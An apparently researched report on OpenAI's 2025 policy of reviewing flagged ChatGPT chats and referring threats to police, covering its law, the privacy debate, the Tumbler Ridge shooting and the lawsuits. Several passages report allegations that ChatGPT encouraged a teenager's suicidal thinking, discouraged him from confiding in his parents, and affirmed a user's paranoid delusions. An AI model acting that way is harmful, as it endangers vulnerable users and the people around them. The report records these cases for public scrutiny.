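# OpenAI's 2025 disclosure that ChatGPT conversations may be referred to police

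## What OpenAI disclosed and how a conversation reaches the police

Hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to write, look things up and, often, talk about their own lives. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that its staff read conversations that software flags as possible plans to hurt someone, and that it may report the most serious cases to the police. In such a report, called a referral, OpenAI chooses to give the police information about a user without a court order. Users and privacy advocates objected. Six months later, the company came under attack for not having told the police about the future Tumbler Ridge school shooter, whom it had banned in June 2025, before the disclosure.

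### The post of 26 August 2025

OpenAI made the disclosure in one short paragraph of *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post mostly about suicide and mental distress. When the company detects users "who are planning to harm others", it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. If those reviewers decide that a case involves "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", OpenAI "may refer it to law enforcement".

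OpenAI did not define the key words in its post. "Imminent" could mean within the hour or within the month, and OpenAI did not say whether a user must have named a victim, a date or a weapon. "Serious" harm includes killing, but reviewers have to decide for themselves whether a threatened beating qualifies. The most important word is "may", because it lets OpenAI choose whether to contact the police even after reviewers have found an imminent threat. OpenAI therefore made no commitment to the people under threat. It also did not say which police force it would contact, how much of the conversation it would hand over, or whether the user would ever find out. The referral threshold, the level of risk at which OpenAI reports a user, was therefore public only in outline.

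On the day the post appeared, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself in April at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing. (A flag is a mark that an automated system places on a conversation or account that may break OpenAI's rules.) OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and has said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

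OpenAI did not mention *Raine v. OpenAI* in the post. It cited "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, and explained that it had meant to wait until after its next major update to share more. OpenAI stated that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, "given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions", though it later narrowed this exclusion for teenagers. Under the policy as published, a reviewer who had read all of Adam Raine's messages would therefore have had no grounds for calling the police. For people at risk of suicide, the post offered crisis lines and plans for parental controls and emergency contacts.

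Privacy is also a slightly odd reason for excluding conversations about self-harm, since conversations about hurting someone else are just as private. OpenAI presumably treats the two differently because threats to others put a third person in danger, though it did not say so.

### From detection to referral

The August post barely explains how detection works. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, gives a fuller account. It describes the system as it was eight months later, and parts of that system may not have existed in August 2025.

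Automated systems first analyse what users write and how they behave. They use classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats and harmless questions; reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files; and blocklists, which catch items that OpenAI has listed in advance. Hash-matching can do little to detect a plan that someone types in their own words, so OpenAI presumably relies mostly on classifiers and reasoning models for that. Neither post gives an error rate. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimate the severity of content, though it was writing about blocking ChatGPT's replies, not about threats to others.

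After software flags an exchange, trained staff read it along with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. They do this because software can detect a worrying phrase without identifying the intent behind it. A novelist's murder scene, for example, may use most of the same words as a real plan. According to OpenAI, these reviewers have limited access to user information, work inside secure systems and are subject to confidentiality requirements. The company did not say how many reviewers there are or how far back into a user's history they can go.

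The reviewer may dismiss the flag or give it low priority. If the user's offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It can also close the user's other accounts and watch for new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user.

A limited subset of cases gets a deeper investigation. Staff assess the overall risk against "structured criteria", which OpenAI did not list, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. In August OpenAI wrote that it "may" do this, but this later description omits that word.

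A ban and a referral are separate decisions with separate tests. OpenAI can judge a person dangerous enough to ban but not dangerous enough to report, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case. A user who loses an account by mistake can appeal and get it back. The April post mentions no appeal for someone reported to the police who was never going to harm anyone, and it is hard to see what an appeal could achieve once officers have the information.

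### Three routes to the police

Police also obtain conversations from OpenAI through legal requests and through reports of child sexual abuse material. (They can read chats on a seized phone too, but that does not involve the company.)

A legal request is a warrant, subpoena or court order that requires OpenAI to hand over user data. Under the *Government User Data Request Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, US authorities need at least a subpoena for non-content data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details. They need a warrant or its equivalent for content, meaning what the user typed or uploaded and what ChatGPT answered. The request must identify the account unambiguously and specify a time period.

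Investigators sometimes seek an account without knowing whose it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a federal warrant from September 2025 in a child exploitation case. Investigators knew the suspect only by an online username, but the suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors used that prompt, its approximate date and ChatGPT's response to specify the user, and the warrant compelled OpenAI to disclose the user's identity.

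The police can ask OpenAI for data in an emergency, but nothing compels it to answer. The officer has to describe the emergency, explain why there is no time for ordinary legal process, and show how the data would help avert the harm. The July 2024 version of OpenAI's policy already included an exception for danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2024).

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page has the latest counts, which cover January to June 2026. For July to December 2025, OpenAI also reported how often it disclosed any information.

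| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure, July–December 2025 | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content roughly doubled from one half-year to the next and non-content requests nearly tripled, but the totals are still tiny. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), written before the 2026 figures existed, called the number of government demands "shockingly minuscule" for a company whose weekly users exceed a tenth of the world's population. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. The report does not give reasons for the other nine, and some may have been defective. The table excludes national security demands because US law allows OpenAI to publish them only in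 ranges. The range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

Reports of child sexual abuse are far more numerous. US law requires online providers to send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement agencies. NCMEC notes that the REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025. Alongside the 2025 figure, OpenAI explained that it may file several reports on the same user or image, and that the total includes supplementary reports on cases it has already sent in, so the figures are not counts of people.

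The transparency page gives no figure for referrals. The protections in the request policy do not cover them either, because that policy applies only when a government asks for data. In it, OpenAI promises to notify a user before disclosing data in response to a government demand, unless the law forbids this or exceptional circumstances, such as a dangerous emergency, justify withholding notice. The policy includes no such promise for cases OpenAI refers to the police itself. OpenAI can also offer the police the text of a chat without the warrant they would need to compel its disclosure.

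### The law on emergency disclosure

The main American statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers of communication and remote computing services may do with the contents of their customers' communications. Section 2702 of title 18 lists the exceptions under which a provider may disclose those contents voluntarily. One exception covers reports to NCMEC. The one that fits a police referral is paragraph (b)(8), which in the U.S. Code (2010) allows a provider to disclose contents to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

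Under this wording, the provider's belief must be sincere but need not be correct, which gives OpenAI considerable room for false positives. The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency", so it does not allow OpenAI to routinely hand over a user's whole history. It permits disclosure but does not require it. Because "any person" includes the user, the exception did not force OpenAI to keep self-harm cases from the police, which was the company's own choice.

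Another paragraph, (b)(7), allows a provider to give police contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. A company that scans conversations on purpose would have some difficulty arguing that it obtained them inadvertently. If so, a referral in a worrying but non-urgent case has a weaker legal basis than one in an emergency.

All this assumes that the Act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote it with email and rented computer storage in mind, and it covers only "electronic communication services" and "remote computing services". Pfefferkorn argues that OpenAI is at least one of these and that both prompts and replies count as contents. She points out that courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication for over 20 years, even though only a machine is at the other end, and that they have treated search queries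 as contents. The application for the Sherlock Holmes warrant also cited the Act, though she allows that the agent may have pasted in standard language without much thought. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie thought many chatbots "likely" fall under the Act. But Pfefferkorn acknowledges that courts had not yet had the chance to apply its definitions to AI companies.

The Act does not prevent emergency referrals whether or not it covers ChatGPT, because paragraph (b)(8) permits them and the ban on disclosure applies only to services the Act covers. Its coverage matters more in cases short of an emergency, where the Act, if it applies, may be the main federal obstacle to OpenAI's disclosing whatever it chooses. The Congressional Research Service found in May 2026 that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy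 in their chat histories. That constitutional question bears more on police demands than on a company's decision to volunteer information, because the Fourth Amendment restrains searches by the government.

Canada's rules are looser in one respect and stricter in another. Section 7(3) of the Government of Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), usually called PIPEDA, lists the cases in which an organisation may disclose personal information without the person's knowledge or consent. Two of them suit a referral:

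- Under paragraph (d), an organisation may go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law that "has been, is being or is about to be committed".
- Under paragraph (e), it may disclose information to a person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens "the life, health or security of an individual". It must then inform the person whom the information is about, in writing and without delay, if that person is alive.

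Paragraph (d) does not require serious injury or oblige the company to inform the user. The words "about to be" imply some nearness in time, but the paragraph also covers offences already committed, and some threats are themselves offences. On its face, Canadian law therefore let OpenAI report users at a lower level of risk than the company had chosen. Parliament last amended the Act in March 2025, so these provisions were in force when the August post appeared. Like the American exception, they permit disclosure but do not require it.

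### What the privacy policy already allowed

OpenAI had reserved the right to go to the police before August 2025. Its *Korea privacy policy* (2025), dated 27 June, was in force when the post came out. The policy allows the company to share personal data, including information about a user's interaction with its services, with government authorities on any of six grounds. One is protecting the safety of users or the public. Another is a finding, "in our sole discretion", that someone has violated OpenAI's terms, its policies or the law. The clause does not require harm to be imminent, serious or physical.

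OpenAI also used this wording outside Korea. OpenAI's *Privacy policy* (2023) has nearly the same list under the heading "Legal Requirements", and so does OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), from September of that year, so American users almost certainly had the same terms in August 2025.

OpenAI's public documents also disclosed monitoring. According to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026), the company told developers in November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, that it would use "automated and manual methods" to look for violations. The privacy policy of June 2025 listed preventing illegal activity and misuse among the purposes for which OpenAI uses personal data. By September 2026, OpenAI wrote more bluntly of "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms".

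The August post told users in plain language that a person might read a conversation about hurting someone and might then call the police. It gave OpenAI no new power, and the practice it described was much narrower than the privacy policy allows, limited to imminent threats of serious physical harm to others. Because those limits appeared in a blog post and not in the policy, OpenAI could raise or lower the referral threshold without changing the terms its users had accepted.

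## The privacy backlash and the limits of confidentiality, 2025

OpenAI's terms had long allowed it to share chats with the police, but many users seem to have learned this only from the August post, and they were angry. Al-Sibai collected reactions that week for the technology site Futurism in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The critics included a public defender, a novelist and a historian of Russia. Most wrote only a line or two, and none set out a full argument.

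### Being watched

Michelle Martin, a labour researcher at Harvard Law School, called ChatGPT a "surveillance, theft and death machine" that was now getting more surveillance "to balance out the death". Charles McGuinness, an AI developer and blogger, recalled Edward Snowden's revelation in 2013 that large technology companies had cooperated with US government spying. McGuinness thought it "not paranoid" to suspect that OpenAI was already forwarding interesting chats, but offered no evidence that it was. Other critics predicted, more modestly, that OpenAI would face pressure to extend its reporting to self-harm, which the August post had excluded, and this came partly true within three weeks.

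Some people object most to having a human read their conversations. A former reviewer, whom the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* calls Sarah, used to feel that the job amounted to reading people's diaries.

The public defender, Stephen Hardwick, raised a problem for criminal defence lawyers. They often write about crimes, and some use AI to sift the evidence that prosecutors hand over. A lawyer cannot safely give a client's secrets to an AI company that might report them. The August threshold requires an imminent threat, so a file about a past crime would rarely meet it, but a lawyer's duty of confidentiality is already at risk once an outsider reads the file.

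Monitoring might also make people say less, including people who would benefit from talking. Some commenters on the technology forum Slashdot drew that lesson under its post *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025). One advised others to keep planned, potential or merely apparent crimes in their heads. A year later, Mike Morgan, a partner at the law firm Morgan & Morgan, described the opposite behaviour in TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). He remarked that a fifteen-year-old may tell a chatbot things "he may not say to a therapist, a parent, or a friend", without realising who could later read them. Both accounts are anecdotal, and both could be right, because people can only censor themselves if they know about the monitoring.

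### Jokes, fiction and swatting

Several Slashdot users worried that reviewers would take them literally. One wrote that they typed all sorts of things just to see how ChatGPT would respond, and that treating this as intent made it a "thought crime". Another imagined a novelist working out a murder plot, or someone trying to win an argument about how hard it would be to assassinate the president. A third replied that a doctor or lawyer may still have a duty to act even if you tell them you were not serious.

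That reply is partly fair, but a doctor can ask what the patient meant, while OpenAI's reviewer has only the transcript and the account's history. People also use chatbots, unlike doctors, for role-play and dark hypotheticals, so an alarming sentence typed to a chatbot is weaker evidence of intent. The August post did not exempt fiction. OpenAI later added such an exemption for a different kind of alert, which tells parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. A July 2026 update to OpenAI's *자녀 보호 기능 소개* (2025), the Korean edition of its post on parental controls, excludes fictional writing, gaming, political discussion, "general anger" and abstract questions from those alerts.

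Swatting means making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would stop a swatter from posing as someone else and typing violent threats into ChatGPT, and how it would work out a user's precise location. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared.

The two questions are connected, because officers need a name and an address, and a swatter can supply false ones. The swatter could open an account in the victim's name or break into the victim's own. Human review might not prevent this, since the swatter could make the threat specific enough to convince the reviewer. Police might also take a report from OpenAI more seriously than an anonymous call. However, a swatter who can already phone the police gains little from a method that works only if software flags the threat and a reviewer believes it. Al-Sibai gave no example of anyone trying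 it.

### Police and people in crisis

The novelist and musician John Darnielle wrote, "Ah yes involve the police. That'll surely help." Many readers also objected that officers arrive armed, often without good training in calming people down, and can turn a mental health crisis into a death. Al-Sibai cited a man whom police had killed earlier that year during a crisis linked to ChatGPT.

The man was Alexander Taylor, a 35-year-old from Port St. Lucie, Florida. Al-Sibai reported elsewhere that Taylor had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia and had previously used ChatGPT without trouble. His father, Kent, told the local TV station WPTV that Alexander had been using AI to write a dystopian novel about corporations that take over the world through AI. Alexander named the chatbot Juliet. According to a People magazine summary in Ground News' *How an Intimate Relationship with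 ChatGPT Led to a Man's Shooting* (2025), he became infatuated with it and then distraught, believing that someone had killed it. The summary dates his death to 25 April 2025.

The website Suggest gives the sequence of events. Kent told his son Alexander that the AI was "just an echo chamber", and Alexander hit him in the face. Kent called 911. Alexander took a kitchen knife and said he would commit "suicide by cop", so Kent called again to warn the police. While waiting outside, Alexander told ChatGPT that he was "dying today", and it answered with crisis counselling resources. When officers arrived, he charged at them with the knife, and they shot him. Kent says the officers failed to follow protocol despite his warnings.

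The case is good evidence for the critics' general point, even though OpenAI did not send those officers. The police had an accurate warning from someone who knew Alexander well, and he died anyway. Officers acting on a referral might know much less, perhaps only a name and some alarming messages. However, Alexander's final messages were about his own death, and under the August policy OpenAI did not refer such messages to the police. The novel also makes the problem of fiction look harder than the Slashdot users supposed, because a reviewer might not have been able to tell where the story stopped and the delusion began.

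### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Not everyone blamed OpenAI for the policy. Ari Cohn, lead counsel for tech policy at the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, called it an "entirely predictable course correction" after lawsuits and a press campaign over what unwell people had done. A Slashdot user complained that people who had just demanded scanning for suicidal users were now surprised to find OpenAI scanning. (Another pointed out that these may not have been the same people.)

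Pressure in that direction grew within days of the post. On 5 August, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, had found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive. Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself. He believed that she was spying on him and trying to poison him through his car's air vents. At the end of the month, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had shared these beliefs with ChatGPT and that its replies had affirmed them. The replies had put his risk of delusion at "near zero" and treated new packaging on a vodka bottle as a sign of a covert attempt to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2026).

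It isn't clear that the August policy would have led anyone at OpenAI to step in. In the exchanges that became public, Soelberg appears as the target of a plot, not as someone planning an attack, and a system meant to detect users "planning to harm others" could easily miss a frightened man. He had also posted many of his chats publicly on YouTube and Instagram. The estate's main complaint is about what ChatGPT told him, which a better referral system would not have changed.

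### Privilege and the charge of contradiction

Altman had recently called for users to have the kind of privacy they get with a "therapist or a lawyer or a doctor". Al-Sibai thought the August policy seemed to contradict this. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, a post of 16 September, Altman (2025) argued that conversations with AI should have the same protection as privileged talks with doctors and lawyers, and wrote that OpenAI was lobbying policymakers for this. He added that there would be exceptions, "like privilege in other categories". Automated systems would monitor for serious misuse, and OpenAI might have human reviewers look at threats to life, plans to harm others and society-wide dangers such as a massive cyberattack.

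Strictly speaking, a company can consistently want its users' chats to be privileged while reserving the right to report a user who seems about to kill someone. Privilege is a legal rule that keeps certain private communications out of court, whoever demands them, whereas a referral to police is voluntary.

The gap that Altman wanted to fill is also real. According to TechSpot, a Washington Post review found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years, and the true number is probably higher. In one, a teenager was suing social media companies over addiction and harm to his mental health. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, including a conversation in which he asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement.

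OpenAI took a similar position against The New York Times, which was suing it and wanted 20 million chats, randomly sampled from December 2022 to November 2024, as evidence. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), published on 12 November, OpenAI wrote that the Times hoped to find users getting around its paywall. It also wrote that the newspaper had originally asked for 1.4 billion chats and had turned down an offer of targeted searches for its own articles. OpenAI was removing personal details from the sample to comply with a court order, while continuing to challenge the order.

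OpenAI could reasonably resist that demand and still make referrals, because the demand covered millions of people with no connection to the lawsuit, while a referral concerns one person whom reviewers consider dangerous. OpenAI's language about privacy was harder to reconcile with the referral policy. "Your private conversations are yours," wrote Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, who promised encryption that would make chats inaccessible even to OpenAI. He then made the same exception as Altman, under which a small team might review threats to life and plans to harm others. Stuckey promised more details but did not explain how chats could be inaccessible to OpenAI if its reviewers could read them.

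OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the privilege Altman was advocating, since it would have given the company a stronger reason to refuse the Times. That doesn't make privilege a bad idea.

### The therapist comparison

One Slashdot user argued that Altman was consistent because therapists and doctors have to report their clients' crimes, or intended crimes, to the police. This overstates the law. US therapists generally have no duty to report a patient's past crimes, with exceptions such as child abuse. But they may often break confidentiality over a serious threat of violence, and in some states they must act on one. The American Bar Association's model rules also allow lawyers to reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm.

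The best-known case on therapists is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but Tatiana Tarasoff's family argued that the psychologist could readily have identified her as the woman he meant. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

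Her parents sued. The court held that when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. Some other states impose a similar duty, while others only permit a warning.

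*Tarasoff* therefore supports Altman on the narrow point that confidentiality can have an exception for threats. But the court created a duty to the person in danger, while OpenAI's August post left the decision to the company. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* told the police, but nobody warned the woman. OpenAI's post did not mention contacting the person under threat.

Therapists and OpenAI also learn of threats differently. A therapist knows the patient, often over months, and can ask what a remark meant, arrange more sessions or seek a hospital bed before calling anyone. Therapists can lose their licence, and they normally explain the limits of confidentiality at the start. OpenAI's reviewers first encounter a user through a flagged transcript. The most important difference is that a therapist hears a threat without searching for it, and the exception to confidentiality applies only to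 the patient who makes it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by November 2025, and OpenAI can find the rare dangerous ones only by having software screen everyone's conversations.

Scale can also be an argument for monitoring. Some people may tell a chatbot what they would tell nobody else, so no therapist would be able to warn anyone. I think this is OpenAI's strongest argument, but it supports having some system for detecting threats more than calling that system confidential.

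### The September rules for teenagers

Altman's September post also limited the August exclusion of self-harm cases to adults. He put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, writing that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities "in case of imminent harm". He had earlier called such a step "very reasonable" in an interview, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI signals possible policy shift on suicide among younger users*.

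To apply the new rule, OpenAI had to know which users were teenagers. It planned to estimate age from how people used ChatGPT and to treat doubtful cases as under 18. An adult mistaken for a teenager could therefore, in principle, fall under the rule that allowed OpenAI to contact the authorities.

It is unclear whether the police part of the rule ever took effect. On 29 September, the company launched alerts for parents who link their account to their teenager's. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) said the company was still working out when and how to reach the police or other emergency services. Its April 2026 post on community safety describes police notification only for harm to others. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) mentions notifying parents but not the police.

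OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), published in May, describes a voluntary feature for adults. A user can name one person whom the company may alert if software and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT tells the user that the contact may be alerted, and the contact receives a general reason but no transcript. This answers much of the privacy objection because users choose in advance who would be contacted, but it doesn't help people who never set it up.

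The alerts to parents may not work reliably either. In tests reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), researchers at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, and no parent received an alert. Child psychiatrists judged that 541 of 990 prompts on an older test account, before the August launch, warranted crisis resources. That account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. On another account, tested after the launch, two alerts arrived within the hour.

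OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some of the new test accounts had not been linked that long, which weakens the result, but others had, and Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation. The group concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying chats than on how serious any one message is. If so, a teenager who mentions suicide to ChatGPT for the first time may not set off an alert, and nothing would then prompt OpenAI to contact the parents, let alone the police.

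## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the change in the threshold, 2026

In August 2025, critics worried that OpenAI would report too many people to the police. Two months earlier, the company had decided not to report a teenager in British Columbia who later killed eight people. When that decision became public in February 2026, OpenAI faced complaints that it reported too few.

### The decision of June 2025

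In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a 17-year-old living in the small mining town of Tumbler Ridge, described gun violence scenarios to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human review. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), which relies largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some of them thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

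OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account, and that it considered calling the police. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the activity did not meet the company's criteria, which required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The details of who argued for what come from the Journal's sources. Outsiders can't easily judge which side was right, because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) redacted the description of the chats from the court documents released in August 2026.

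OpenAI told the Journal that it balances the risk of violence with users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. Critics of the August post had raised much the same concerns, so in this case the company showed the restraint they wanted. Canadian privacy law does not appear to have required it.

### The attack and the second account

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

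After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its checks for returning banned users had missed. The families now suing OpenAI allege, in passages quoted by Futurism, that she "simply followed OpenAI's own instructions" for opening a new account after a ban.

CFJC Today's *Court documents reveal confusion around number of shooters in Tumbler Ridge killings* (2026) reports that on 15 February the FBI told Canadian investigators that OpenAI had located two accounts. On 20 February the investigators read in the Journal that OpenAI had reviewed and banned one of the accounts the previous June. The court documents do not make clear whether OpenAI had already told them this. On 6 March a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the records of both accounts within 14 days. An RCMP officer wrote in the application for the order that, to the officer's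 knowledge, OpenAI was not under investigation.

### Ottawa's demands

Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to a meeting on 24 February, which three other ministers also attended. The ministers left "disappointed". Two days later, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), promised in a letter to Solomon that the company would set up a direct point of contact with Canadian police, improve its detection of returning offenders and periodically reassess how sensitive its automated systems should be. She also disclosed that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria for referrals.

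David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the changes "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge. He argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds, especially when they face no apparent consequences for failing to meet them, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

Solomon then told Altman that OpenAI should reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). He also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the company's new procedures.

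This request was sensible, because if the account from June 2025 would qualify under the new criteria, other accounts from that year might too, and their users could still be dangerous. Counting the cases that failed the old test but passed the new one would also show how far the threshold had moved. Solomon said Altman had told him the reassessments were already under way. OpenAI would not comment, and Altman's answer, as Osman reported it, included neither a number of cases nor a deadline.

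### Three wordings of the threshold

OpenAI's main public descriptions of its referral threshold are the August 2025 post, O'Leary's letter and the April 2026 post on community safety.

| | Post, 26 August 2025 | Letter, 26 February 2026 | Post, 28 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of risk | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "an imminent and credible risk" | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
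| What the user must have said | Not specified | Need not discuss target, means and timing | Need not "explicitly" discuss target, means and timing |
| What OpenAI does | "may refer" the case | Treats the case as "meriting" a referral | "we notify law enforcement" |

The main change is in the middle row. The target is the person or place under threat, the means is the weapon or method, and the timing is when the attack will happen. Someone who writes that they will take their mother's rifle to a named school on Friday has supplied all three. The Journal's description of the June chats sounds closer to someone describing shootings over several days, who may not have supplied any of them.

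O'Leary implied that the absence of these elements used to count heavily against a referral. Explaining the June decision, she wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The newer criteria refer to risk instead. A reviewer can look for a plan in the transcript, but has to infer risk from what the user wrote. The change should help OpenAI identify dangerous people who don't disclose the details of their plans, but it should also produce more of the false positives that Slashdot users had feared.

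Some of the other differences may just be loose drafting. O'Leary wrote of a "potential risk of imminent violence", which is a very low bar if read literally, because a risk is already only a possibility. In April, OpenAI tightened this slightly by requiring that the violence be credible as well as imminent. The April post also omits the words "serious physical", although it is plainly about grave violence.

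All three texts keep the word "imminent", which doesn't fit this case well. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, too late to count as imminent in the ordinary sense, so OpenAI's judgement in June may have been correct on that point, despite the terrible outcome. Yet O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account if it discovered it today. Either the chats looked more urgent than they turned out to be, or OpenAI now reads "imminent" more loosely than its ordinary meaning.

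O'Leary's admission is important but limited. She conceded that the new rules would have produced a different result, but not that anyone had misapplied the old ones. She was also writing after the shooting. A reviewer reading similar messages from another user would not know whether violence would follow, and might still decide not to report them.

She said the change was made "several months ago" but gave no exact date. Global News asked exactly when it took effect, after getting no answer to similar questions the day before. Counted back from late February, "several months" most likely means the autumn of 2025, but this is a guess.

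If the guessed date is right, OpenAI lowered its threshold before the attack and not in response to it. This would support the company's claim that it keeps improving its procedures. It would also mean OpenAI had a rule for months under which it would have reported Van Rootselaar, but did not apply it to the account it had already banned. Solomon's recheck would then have been most useful in 2025. Users had only the August post to rely on, and seem to have learned of the lower threshold from a letter to a Canadian minister.

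### The lawsuits

On 29 April 2026, families of people killed or injured in the shooting sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States. Their central claim is that OpenAI was negligent in failing to report the shooter after flagging her account (Brumfiel, 2026, *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT*). They also accuse the company of aiding and abetting the attack. Jones and Jones reported for Reuters that these appeared to be the first US cases to allege that ChatGPT had facilitated a mass shooting.

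Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more complaints in federal court in San Francisco on 2 September. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the families of seven victims had sued in April.

The Journal reported that a dozen OpenAI employees debated the chats in June 2025 and that some wanted to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and that the company should tell the RCMP. If they are right, the case against OpenAI is worse, because its leaders overruled the people whose job was to assess threats rather than settling a disagreement among staff, as the Journal's account suggests.

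The September plaintiffs also allege that the overruling came from the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, and that Lehane and Altman approve decisions about referrals. In one complaint, the teacher Deidre Rushlow alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that a plaintiff believes something but does not know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

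Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, and he denied that political or public relations factors play any part. But in the remarks Bond quoted, he did not deny that some staff had recommended a referral. Altman had apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April for not alerting the police, but in doing so he did not accept the plaintiffs' account of who made the decision or why.

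British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI and Altman on 21 September, also in San Francisco. The province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). It wants compensation for the emergency response and the recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it detects and responds to threats of violence.

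The province alleges that Altman and other executives rejected their safety staff's advice, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so its complaint does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting. Internal messages from June 2025 would be much better evidence, and the plaintiffs may be able to obtain them through the courts. As of early December 2026, no trial has tested any of these claims.

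### Would a report have prevented the attack?

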